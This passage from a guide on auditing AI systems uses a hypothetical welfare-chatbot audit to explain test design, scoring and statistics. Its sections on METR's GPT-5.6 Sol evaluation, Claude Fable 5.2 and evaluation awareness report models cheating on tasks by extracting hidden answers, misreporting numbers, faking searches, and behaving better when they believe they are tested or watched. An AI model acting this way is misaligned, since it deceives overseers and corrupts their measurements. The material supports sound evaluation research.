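Next, the auditors turn each case into a fact sheet. A fluent writer and a person who speaks English as a second language each describe the facts to the chatbot in their own words. *Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (2026) calls this approach a "contextual audit", in which auditors produce inputs the way real users do and judge outputs in the context of their use. Asking a language model to add grammatical mistakes would be cheaper, but real claimants might not make those mistakes. Each message goes into a new conversation, which gives 800 answers.

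The auditors check that both messages in a pair contain the same facts, so that a difference between the answers is more likely to come from the language. But this makes the test less realistic. Second-language writers may leave out more facts because they don't know the official words for them, and a good chatbot would ask for the missing facts. The paired test suits the claim in the matrix, which concerns people who give the same facts. The auditors would need unedited messages to find out how second-language claimants fare overall.

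Because every test case describes an eligible person, a chatbot that told everyone they qualified would pass them all. That would be a fair result for wrongful discouragement, but it wouldn't show the welfare office that the chatbot gives good advice. The auditors therefore also run a smaller set of cases with ineligible people and report those results separately.

### How the definition of failure changes the result

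Suppose the chatbot's 800 answers fall into four kinds.

| Answer to an eligible person | Fluent | Second-language |
|---|---|---|
| Says she qualifies | 360 | 336 |
| Says she qualifies, but that applying is hardly worth it | 20 | 8 |
| Gives no verdict and refers her to a caseworker | 8 | 32 |
| Says she doesn't qualify, or probably doesn't | 12 | 24 |

The auditors could draw the line between success and failure in at least three places.

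| Definition of failure | Fluent | Second-language | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong "ineligible" | 12 (3%) | 24 (6%) | 3 points |
| A wrong "ineligible" or "hardly worth it" | 32 (8%) | 32 (8%) | None |
| Anything except a plain "you qualify" | 40 (10%) | 64 (16%) | 6 points |

Under the first definition, which the auditors chose in advance, the chatbot fails twice as often with second-language writers and exceeds both thresholds. The auditors would use the statistical analysis to check whether chance could explain this gap. Under the second definition, more people are at risk but the gap disappears, because in this invented case the chatbot writes longer answers to fluent messages and uses the extra space to mention how small the payment would be. The third definition doubles the gap, mostly because it counts referrals as failures. This could create a bad incentive, since a supplier could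 improve its score by making the chatbot guess when it should send people to a caseworker.

None of these definitions is simply correct. The audit's agreed scope covers any answer that would lead an eligible person not to apply, and "hardly worth it" might well do that. The auditors chose the narrow definition because it matches the concern in the matrix and scorers can apply it consistently. They should report the result under that definition as the main one, alongside the results under the other two, marked as additional, so that the welfare office can see how much the finding depends on the definition.

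### People as scorers

Someone has to decide which kind each answer belongs to, and the choice of scorer affects what the test measures. Caseworkers know the rules, but claimants can better judge whether "you may be over the limit" would make them give up. Wallach and colleagues describe a similar choice for scoring demeaning text, where the scorers could be linguists, members of the groups concerned or crowdworkers, who cost less but may need more training. For the benefits chatbot, the auditors use caseworkers for the main result and ask a few claimants whether they would still apply after reading the borderline answers. The scorers see the facts of the case and the chatbot's answer but not the claimant's message, so her English can't influence them.

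The auditors first try out the scoring instructions on practice answers. Suppose two caseworkers each score the same 200. Each of them marks 10 as failures, but they agree on only 6 of these. They have given the same score to 192 of the 200 answers, or 96%, which looks excellent. But failures are so rare that two people who each marked 10 answers at random would agree about 90.5% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

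(96 − 90.5) ÷ (100 − 90.5) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For comparison, Bean and colleagues had two experts review each of 46 papers using a detailed list of questions, and the reviewers' agreement still averaged 0.524 on a related measure.

The auditors should then read the eight answers on which the caseworkers disagreed. Perhaps one caseworker counted "you may not qualify, but do apply" as a failure and the other didn't. The auditors can settle this in the instructions and try again with new practice answers. They shouldn't use the 800 test answers for this, because they would be adjusting the rule to fit the result. Some disagreements will remain because some answers are ambiguous, and claimants would probably read them in different ways too.

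### The broadcasters' study of news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a large study of deployed products, shows how well human scoring can work and where it has problems. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published it with the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". The broadcasters opened a new conversation for each question and asked the assistant to use their own news reports where possible.

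A total of 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, added opinion, and context. They didn't know which assistant had written each answer. For each criterion they could choose no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The journalists received written and video instructions with examples, and each broadcaster's team then checked the significant issues they had reported.

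The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%. Counting every issue instead of only significant ones therefore nearly doubles the failure rate. The criterion also changes how the products compare. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the others, largely because of its sourcing. On accuracy alone, all four assistants had significant issues in 18% to 22% of answers, so a reader who cares only about accuracy would have little reason to avoid Gemini.

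The rates also varied widely by broadcaster, from 26% to 67%. Some of this variation may come from real differences between languages or in how much local news the assistants could find, and some probably comes from differences in how strictly journalists scored, as the EBU acknowledges. The study can't separate these causes, because the journalists at each broadcaster scored only their own set of about 120 answers and the methodology gives no figure for agreement between scorers. If every team had also scored the same 50 answers in English, the organisers could have compared the teams' strictness. The teams also rechecked the significant issues, which could remove false alarms but was less likely to find serious errors that a journalist had missed.

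The test conditions differed from ordinary use. The broadcasters lifted the technical blocks that normally keep some assistants from reading their reports, which should have helped the assistants. The questions asked for a particular broadcaster's reports, which few users would do, and this may have produced more sourcing errors than usual. The organisers also had to choose the questions well in advance, so fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly, were probably underrepresented. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. The figures describe products from mid-2025 and are weak evidence about today's, but the design is still a good model for testing what users see.

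### Models as scorers

Caseworkers could score 800 answers in a few days, but not 80,000. For larger tests, auditors often have another model do the scoring, and its errors can distort the results even if it is usually right. Suppose a model scorer catches 75% of the chatbot's failures and wrongly marks 5% of the good answers as failures. It would score about 94% of answers correctly.

| | Real failures | Real failures caught | Good answers marked as failures | Failures reported |
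|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 12 of 400 (3%) | 9 | 19 | 28 (7%) |
| Second-language | 24 of 400 (6%) | 18 | 19 | 37 (9%) |

More than half of the reported failures are false alarms. These add roughly the same number to each group, so the second-language failure rate appears only about a third higher than the fluent rate, when it is really twice as high. The distortion would be worse if the scorer produced more false alarms for one group than the other.

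NAAIMES advises checking a model scorer against human judgements on a representative sample. The sample has to be large when failures are rare. Fifty random answers from this test would contain only two or three real failures, too few to show how many the scorer misses. The auditors can add failures they found while exploring to the sample. They can also give the scorer the correct answer, so that it only has to identify what the chatbot said, not apply the benefit rules itself.

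People can also miss a model's errors if they check only some of its decisions. Bean and colleagues used a model to cut 2,189 papers to 522, after testing it on 50 human-labelled papers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of relevant papers it found with the share of its choices that were relevant, was 84%. Experts then read the 522 and kept 445. They could catch papers the model had wrongly included, but not those it had wrongly excluded.

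People can also be wrong to overrule an automated scorer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the researcher peralice (November 2026) described skimming work by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that a scorer had marked as cheating. Fable's explanations were so convincing that the scorer seemed wrong, but a closer look showed that Fable had misreported numbers in its own code.

NAAIMES warns that automation itself can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. A model can readily detect "you do not qualify" but may be much worse at detecting a tone that would make a nervous claimant close the page.

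### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much one scoring decision can matter. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, a measure of how difficult a task it can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the evaluators start with over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and estimate how long each takes a human expert, usually by paying experts to do it. They have the AI agent try every task six times, then fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

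A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent can work unattended for two hours, or that it succeeds half the time on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious attempts, and several human reviewers then judge how to score them.

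| How METR scored cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The three estimates measure different things. Counting cheating as success measures whether the agent can pass by any means. Counting it as failure measures how often the agent passes without cheating, which may understate its ability, because an agent that cheated might also have been able to solve the task. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

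The confidence interval for the standard method runs from 5 to 40 hours, which excludes both of the other estimates. The interval reflects only how much the estimate might vary under one scoring rule, not uncertainty about whether the rule is right. The choice of rule changed the estimate at least 24-fold, far more than some other judgements in the method. For instance, METR (2026) had noted in January that different conventions for timing the human experts could change a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25.

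METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Publishing all three estimates was good practice, because a reader who saw only the first would not have known how much it depended on how METR treated cheating. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, but METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

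The same problem occurs in a milder form when the benefits chatbot misreads "pension" but still reaches the right answer. The 400-case test counts that answer as a success, because the claimant would apply. If the welfare office wanted to know whether the chatbot understands the rules, the test should count it as a failure.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-scored test can mislead if the model recognises it and acts differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI says each generation of its models is better at recognising tests. The models notice inconsistent replies from simulated tools, made-up data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction. A newer model may therefore recognise a test that an earlier one did not.

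In an OpenAI study, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that the company's models respected warnings more often in real use than in tests. They compared six models in a test with roughly matching cases from real use of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and found gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. How the models interpreted the test's purpose mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% where they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they treated the warnings as a trick.

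Other models behave better when they expect scrutiny. For one task with a tempting shortcut, peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli reports a broader experiment by Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and colleagues. They gave ten models rules that conflicted with values such as sympathy, and told them either that someone might monitor their answers or that nobody would. The models followed the rules about 5 to 50 percentage points more often when told they might be monitored. Most of the ten are old or small by current standards, but the effect varied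 too much between models for auditors to apply a single correction to test results.

Auditors can't rely on models to say when they recognise a test. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol may have been less aware of being tested, or aware without saying so. NAAIMES advises evaluators to report any awareness that a model expresses, but warns that silence doesn't rule it out.

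Test awareness is probably a smaller problem for the benefits chatbot than for an agent with a chance to cheat, because recognising a test can stop a model from taking a shortcut but doesn't by itself correct a misread word. The chatbot might still reason more carefully if it recognised the test, and 800 tidy messages that each contain every relevant fact don't look much like a welfare office's normal traffic. If it took equal extra care with both groups, the measured failure rates would be too low, but the second-language rate might still be higher. If the fluent messages looked more artificial than the others, the measured gap between the groups would be unreliable.

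The auditors can check for this by resending some of the messages with an added sentence saying they are part of a test. If the failure rate changes, the chatbot is sensitive to such cues, and the original result may not hold in real use. If it doesn't change, the chatbot may already have recognised the test. Deeper access to the model can help the auditors tell whether it did. Without that access, the best check is to have caseworkers score a sample of real conversations in which claimants gave enough facts to establish that they were eligible.

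## Testing statistically: rates, differences and rare failures

The earlier tally of the chatbot test showed 24 failures among the second-language messages. Suppose the third caseworker then rules on the disputed answers, without knowing who wrote the messages, and adds six failures, all answers that referred the claimant to a caseworker but also told her she was probably over the limit. The final count is 12 failures in 400 fluent messages (3%) and 30 in 400 second-language messages (7.5%). Another 400 cases would have given slightly different figures, so the auditors need to estimate how far these might be from the true rates.

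### A failure rate and its interval

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. The standard error measures how much the result would typically vary from one draw to the next. For a failure rate p in n independent cases, it is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

and the usual 95% confidence interval is p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the second-language messages, the standard error is √(0.075 × 0.925 ÷ 400), or 1.3 percentage points, which gives an interval of 4.9% to 10.1%. If the auditors repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. The interval doesn't allow for scoring mistakes, or for test messages that differ from real ones.

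The formula also relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when the sample is small or failures are rare. In simulated tests with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If there are no failures at all, the standard error is zero, so 20 clean answers would appear to prove that the chatbot never fails. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or Wilson's interval, which is

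(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 20 clean answers, Wilson's interval runs from 0% to 16%. The choice of formula also matters for the chatbot.

| Messages | Failures | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 12 of 400 (3%) | 1.3% to 4.7% | 1.7% to 5.2% |
| Second-language | 30 of 400 (7.5%) | 4.9% to 10.1% | 5.3% to 10.5% |

The auditors had set a 5% threshold for concern. The usual formula puts the fluent rate clearly below that threshold, but the second-language rate could be on either side. With Wilson's formula, the second-language rate is clearly above the threshold, and it is the fluent rate that could be on either side. Miller recommends the usual formula, but mostly has larger tests in mind. Wilson's is safer here and just as easy to compute, and the auditors should name it in their preregistered plan.

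### The same cases, written twice

The second-language failure rate is 4.5 points higher than the fluent rate. If the two groups of messages described different claimants, the standard error of the difference would be

√(SE₁² + SE₂²) = √(0.0085² + 0.0132²) = 0.0157

The 95% interval would then run from 1.4 to 7.6 points, and the p-value would be about 0.004. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if language made no difference.

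But every case appears twice, once in each kind of English, and this calculation ignores that.

| | Second-language version passes | Second-language version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent version passes | 366 | 22 |
| Fluent version fails | 4 | 8 |

Some cases are hard in any English. Eight fail in both versions, although only about one would if the failures were unrelated. Comparing each case with itself removes this shared difficulty. The auditors score a case +1 if only the second-language version fails, −1 if only the fluent version fails, and 0 otherwise. The average score is (22 − 4) ÷ 400, again 4.5 points, but its standard error is smaller:

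√((26/400 − 0.045²) ÷ 400) = 0.0125

The interval narrows to between 2.0 and 7.0 points. With separate cases, the auditors would have needed about 625 in each group instead of 400 to get the same precision. Miller calls this kind of gain "free" because it needs no extra data.

McNemar's test gives the matching p-value. It uses only the 26 cases in which the two versions had different results. If language made no difference, each of these cases would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 4 would then be about 0.0005.

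The auditors can also report that second-language writers are 2.5 times as likely to get a wrong "no", a ratio with a paired 95% interval of about 1.5 to 4.2. This ratio measures how unequal the treatment is, but the number of people affected depends on the difference between the two rates. If 2,000 eligible second-language claimants a year gave the same facts as fluent writers would, the difference would mean that 90 more of them were wrongly discouraged, with an interval of roughly 40 to 140. If the failure rates were 0.03% and 0.075%, the ratio would be the same, but the difference would affect about one person a year.

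### Testing twenty things at once

Suppose this comparison is one of 20 that the auditors planned for different cells of the ethical matrix. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no real difference. With 20 independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% among the 20 tests, so each result needs a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025. It works even if the tests are related, because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the individual chances. The paired result (0.0005) passes and the unpaired one (0.004) doesn't. The auditors would have to use the paired test even if it had given the larger p-value, because they designed the study in pairs.

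With the correction, the auditors would need almost twice as many cases to keep the same chance of detecting a real difference. They can reduce the number of extra cases by choosing one or two main comparisons in advance and labelling the rest as exploratory. The number of tests they correct for must include any they ran but left out of the report. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can calculate paired and clustered results and apply the correction, but nobody can correct for tests that the auditors don't disclose.

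### How many cases are enough

To estimate a single rate to within a margin E, auditors need about 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ E² independent cases, so halving the margin takes four times as many cases. For a rate near 5%, a margin of 2 percentage points takes about 460 cases and a margin of 1 point takes about 1,825.

Detecting a difference usually takes more. Auditors have to choose the smallest difference that matters, δ, and how often they want to detect it. For a paired test at the 5% level that detects a real difference of that size 80% of the time, Miller's formula simplifies to

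n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V ÷ δ²

where V is the variance of the case-by-case differences. In one of Miller's examples, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions.

For the chatbot, V is about 0.063, and the auditors had decided that a gap of 2 points would concern them. They would need about 1,235 pairs to detect a gap that small reliably. With 400 pairs, they could reliably detect only gaps of about 3.5 points or more. They detected the chatbot's gap because it was large. If they had found no significant difference, the welfare office could not have concluded that the gap was below 2 points. Auditors should therefore calculate how many pairs they need before they start, taking V from a pilot or an earlier audit.

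### Repeated runs and related cases

Auditors may want to send each test message several times, as they did when exploring the chatbot. This averages out the randomness in the answers, but not the randomness in which test cases were chosen. In one of Miller's examples, the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Asking each one twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and further repetition can't bring the total reduction above two thirds.

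The gain may be smaller in practice. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times with each of two prompts. About 80% of the time, a model either solved a problem in all five runs or failed it in all five. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. The randomness setting was fairly low, and a higher one would make repetition more useful.

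Zhou and colleagues also show that counting five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results makes the interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking were statistically indistinguishable. Auditors should average the runs for each case first, then calculate the standard error across cases. Running each case two or three times is still worthwhile, because it shows whether the case fails every time or only sometimes.

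Cases can also be related to one another. If each group contains m cases and the correlation within a group is ρ, the variance grows by a factor known as the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

An auditing agent could generate a hundred conversations from each of four situations. If results from the same situation had a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 30.7, and the 400 conversations would give only about as much information as 13 independent ones. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

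The chatbot's 400 pairs came from different applications, but the same person may have written messages for several of them. Suppose 20 people each wrote 20 of the second-language messages, and results for the same writer had a correlation of 0.1. The design effect would be 2.9, the interval for the gap would widen to between 0.3 and 8.7 points, and the p-value would rise to about 0.035. The gap would no longer be significant after the Bonferroni correction. If a single Spanish speaker had written all the messages, the auditors would have measured only how well the chatbot handles her writing and could not generalise to other second-language writers.

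Correcting for this afterwards is difficult with only a few groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied mathematics problems generated from templates. With 100 problems from ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%. Estimating the correlation from separate pilot data brought it close to 95%, but this method did less well when a model had 16 attempts at each problem and needed only one success. Auditors can avoid most of the problem by recruiting more writers, which improves the test more than asking the same writers for more messages. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a US government publication, recommend statistical models that also estimate how difficult each item is and where the variation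 comes from.

### Explainable Fairness

Once auditors have found a gap between groups, the auditee may reply that there is a good reason for it. *Explainable Fairness* (2022), ORCAA's framework for judging such replies, starts from the rule that no group should fare better than another on average without a valid explanation. It has five steps:

1. Choose an outcome, such as who gets a loan.
2. Infer each person's race, sex or other protected characteristic if the records don't include it.
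3. Measure the outcome for each group.
4. If there is a difference, consider which other factors could legitimately account for it.
5. Measure the difference again, taking those factors into account.

Choosing which outcome to measure already involves judgement. In *Auditing as Policy* (2023), O'Neil considers software that scores job applicants and sorts them into three tiers. An auditor could compare men's and women's average scores, their shares of each tier or their chances of an interview, and would need different data for each.

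ORCAA's main example is car insurance, and the outcome is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that the insurer pays out in claims. A group with more accidents may pay higher premiums, but its claims are higher too, so this difference largely cancels out. What remains is the insurer's expenses and profit. Expenses might legitimately differ between groups, but ORCAA thinks profit probably can't. The auditors estimate each customer's race from name and address, then fit a regression:

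loss ratio = c + β × race + error

The race variable is 1 for customers whom the method classes as white, Asian or Pacific Islander, and 0 for everyone else. If β were 0.06, the first group would get back 6 cents more in claims for every dollar of premium. The insurer might then argue that credit scores explain the gap. ORCAA applies a balancing test to such a factor by dividing how well it predicts the loss ratio by how well race predicts the factor. Both are measured as r², the share of the variation that a regression explains. A factor scores high if it predicts the loss ratio well and race predicts it poorly. The auditors add the factors that pass to the regression and check whether the gap remains.

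The dispute is over which factors should pass. ORCAA leaves the cut-off values blank for regulators to set. In notes on the slides, Jacob Appel gives the value of the car as a difficult case. Some costs, such as a minimum commission, are the same for any car, so they make up a larger share of the premium on a cheap one. Appel thinks the factor has to be allowed even if it is highly correlated with race. He suggests requiring a clear causal link to expenses, but says this still needs to be worked out. A causal link is a better standard than a correlation, because a factor can predict costs just by standing in for race. But it doesn't settle everything, since the insurer chose to pay a minimum commission and could choose differently.

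The welfare office might similarly point out that the chatbot's gap disappears once the auditors account for ambiguous words, which are more common in second-language messages. That would explain how the harm happens without justifying it, since the chatbot's job is to understand what claimants write. Income would be a legitimate factor to account for because the benefit depends on it, but the paired test already holds income constant.

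The framework could also let a company with little data pass despite a large disparity, because auditors are to stop if β is very small or not statistically significant. If the chatbot's failure rates had come from 40 pairs instead of 400, the interval for the gap would have run from about −3 to 12 points. The gap wouldn't have been statistically significant, but it could still have been much larger than the office would accept. A stricter rule would clear the company only if the whole interval lay below an agreed limit.

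### The four-fifths rule

Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, counted more than 70 metrics for measuring unfairness. They also noted that New York City's law on hiring software requires an assessment of disparate impact but sets no threshold for passing. The best-known threshold in US employment practice is the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines of 1978. Agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. For example, an employer that hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants falls below the threshold, because the women's rate is only 70% of the men's.

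The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for sample size. Suppose ten men and ten women apply for jobs, and each has a 50% chance of success. By chance, the ratio will fall below 0.8 about 56% of the time. An employer that hires five men passes if it hires four women but fails if it hires three. The guidelines allow for this, so a larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant.

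The rule can also miss a real disparity when most people get the good outcome. For example, 97% of fluent writers and 92.5% of second-language writers avoid a wrong "no" from the chatbot. The ratio of these rates is 0.95, which easily passes, even though second-language writers are 2.5 times as likely to get a wrong "no" (7.5% against 3%). Auditors who use the rule should also calculate an interval and compare the failure rates.

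### When nothing fails

Suppose the supplier fixes the chatbot, and the auditors then find no failures in 300 new cases. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the auditors can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. For n clean cases, the upper bound is roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 10,000 eligible people use the chatbot in a year, it could still wrongly discourage about 100 of them from claiming.

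To bound the failure rate at 1 in 10,000, auditors need about 30,000 independent cases without a failure, drawn from the same population as real messages. Repeated answers to the same message may not be independent, so 300 answers to 30 messages might support a bound of only about 10%. The bound also assumes that the scorer catches every failure. If it catches only 75%, as in the earlier example of a model scorer, the bound rises to 4 ÷ n.

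### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Few auditors can get people to score 30,000 answers, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures with less human scoring. In one method, a new model writes the next reply in real conversations taken from an older model, and another model counts the failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this method at OpenAI on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their predictions before looking at the results from real use.

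Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between their simulation and the real product. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it was usually better when a rate had changed substantially. Outside auditors can use public conversations instead, with somewhat larger errors.

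Even a million simulated conversations have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting the estimated failure rate for the oversampling. Suppose 2% of real messages to the benefits chatbot contain an ambiguous word. The auditors could test 500 of these messages and 500 others. If the failure rates were 20% and 0.2%, the overall rate would be 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.2%, or about 0.6%. This works only if the auditors know which messages are risky and how common they are.

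Other methods extrapolate from near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimate the probability, however small, that each test message produces the bad behaviour. They then use the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of messages. They assume that the logarithm of this highest probability shrinks towards zero in a regular way as the number of messages grows.

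For example, suppose the riskiest message in 100 triggers a failure 0.03% of the time, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so 1.8% of the time. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −8 and −4, so the logarithm halves with each tenfold increase in the number of messages. The riskiest message in 10,000 should then have a logarithm of −2, which is a probability of 14%, and the riskiest in 100,000 should reach 37%. A test of 1,000 messages with one answer each would probably miss the problem.

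Jones and colleagues used a sample of 900 attempts to misuse a model to forecast the worst of 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. But a forecast that rests on ten messages can change a lot with a different sample. They tested the method only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of messages and assumed that future messages would resemble the test messages. A change in the benefit rules, or a group of claimants missing from the sample, would break that assumption.

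A different approach breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. Auditors keep the 10% of inputs that come closest to a failure, generate similar inputs, keep the worst 10% of those, and so on. If a failure appears after three rounds, its probability is around 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They needed only the models' inputs and outputs, and as few as 200 evaluations.

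The method requires a scale for how close an answer came to failing. Length is easy to measure, but it is less obvious how to measure how close the chatbot came to a wrong "no". Eshra and colleagues also generate prompts artificially from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The probabilities are better suited to comparing models.

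Auditors with access to a model's internal calculations can search those instead. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested this approach on single-word outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Older methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and estimated the probability as zero. Another method tended to overestimate the probability of the rarest events because it treated related parts of the calculation as independent. Parulekar and Liu's own method was often more accurate, but they argue that an overestimate may be preferable when missing a failure would be catastrophic. They used very small models, so the results are weak evidence of how well these methods would work on a commercial chatbot.

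### Testing after release

Once the chatbot is in use, the auditors can have caseworkers score a random sample of real conversations, say 50 a week. If they run an ordinary 5% test every week on all the data so far and raise an alarm at the first significant result, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Over a year, the chance of at least one is nearly a third, even if nothing has changed.

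A sequential test accounts for repeated checks of the results. Suppose the welfare office accepts a failure rate of 5% but wants to know quickly if it reaches 10%. The auditors start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 2 (10% ÷ 5%) after each failure and by about 0.95 (90% ÷ 95%) after each good answer, and raise an alarm if it reaches 20. If the true rate stays at or below 5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however often they check. If the rate is 10% from the start, the alarm comes after about 145 to 180 conversations on average, or three to four weeks.

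The score can fall very low during a good period and then take a long time to recover. After six months at a 2% failure rate, a jump to 10% could go unnoticed for about another year. The auditors can restart the score every quarter and raise the alarm level to 80, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over the year to at most 5%. At that level, they would need about 210 to 250 conversations to detect a rate of 10%. They should also restart the score after every update to the chatbot, because good results from the old version would otherwise hide a fault in the new one.

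An alarm shows that failures have become more common, but not why. The January change in income thresholds could raise the failure rate if nobody had updated the search tool, and so could an advertising campaign that brought in claimants with more complicated circumstances. The auditors could resend the original 400 pairs to check whether the chatbot itself had changed, once a caseworker had confirmed that the new rules hadn't changed the correct answers.

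## Finding limitations that users are not told about

The 400 pairs of messages in the chatbot test came from approved applications, so the failure rates apply to claimants in similar circumstances. They don't show how the chatbot does when, for example, a claimant has four sources of income or asks on behalf of her father. If it does badly in such cases and the welfare office doesn't mention this on its website, the claimant has no reason to doubt the answer.

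Auditors can find some of these limitations by comparing what the product is advertised to do with what the training data could support. If the website offers help with "any benefit question" but the supplier trained and tested the model only on questions from employees, the auditors have reason to doubt its advice to self-employed people even before testing it. They can also vary one condition at a time until performance drops. Suppose the chatbot fails in 3% of cases with up to three sources of income and 22% of cases with four. If only 1 claimant in 100 has four, this adds about 0.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate, and a test of typical cases would probably miss the problem. The auditors should also use the website as a newcomer would, reading only what is on the screen, to see whether anything there hints at the problem.

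### FakeFinder, a detector of face swaps

Two audits by IQT Labs, part of a not-for-profit investor for the US national security community, show this work from start to finish. The lab's *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI* (2023) draws on these and a third audit, which the lab carried out between June 2021 and January 2023. The audited systems are old and small by today's standards, so the results are weak evidence about current models, but the auditors documented their choices and doubts unusually well.

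FakeFinder predicts whether a video is a deepfake, meaning one altered with AI, by combining the predictions of six detector models built by outside teams. In *AI Assurance*, Andrea Brennen and Ryan Ashley describe how they audited it between July and September 2021. Brennen specialised in human-centred design and Ashley in software and security, and the law firm BNH.AI advised them. This was a first-party audit because their own colleagues had put the tool together. Their lab's next audit, of a language model from Facebook, was a third-party one.

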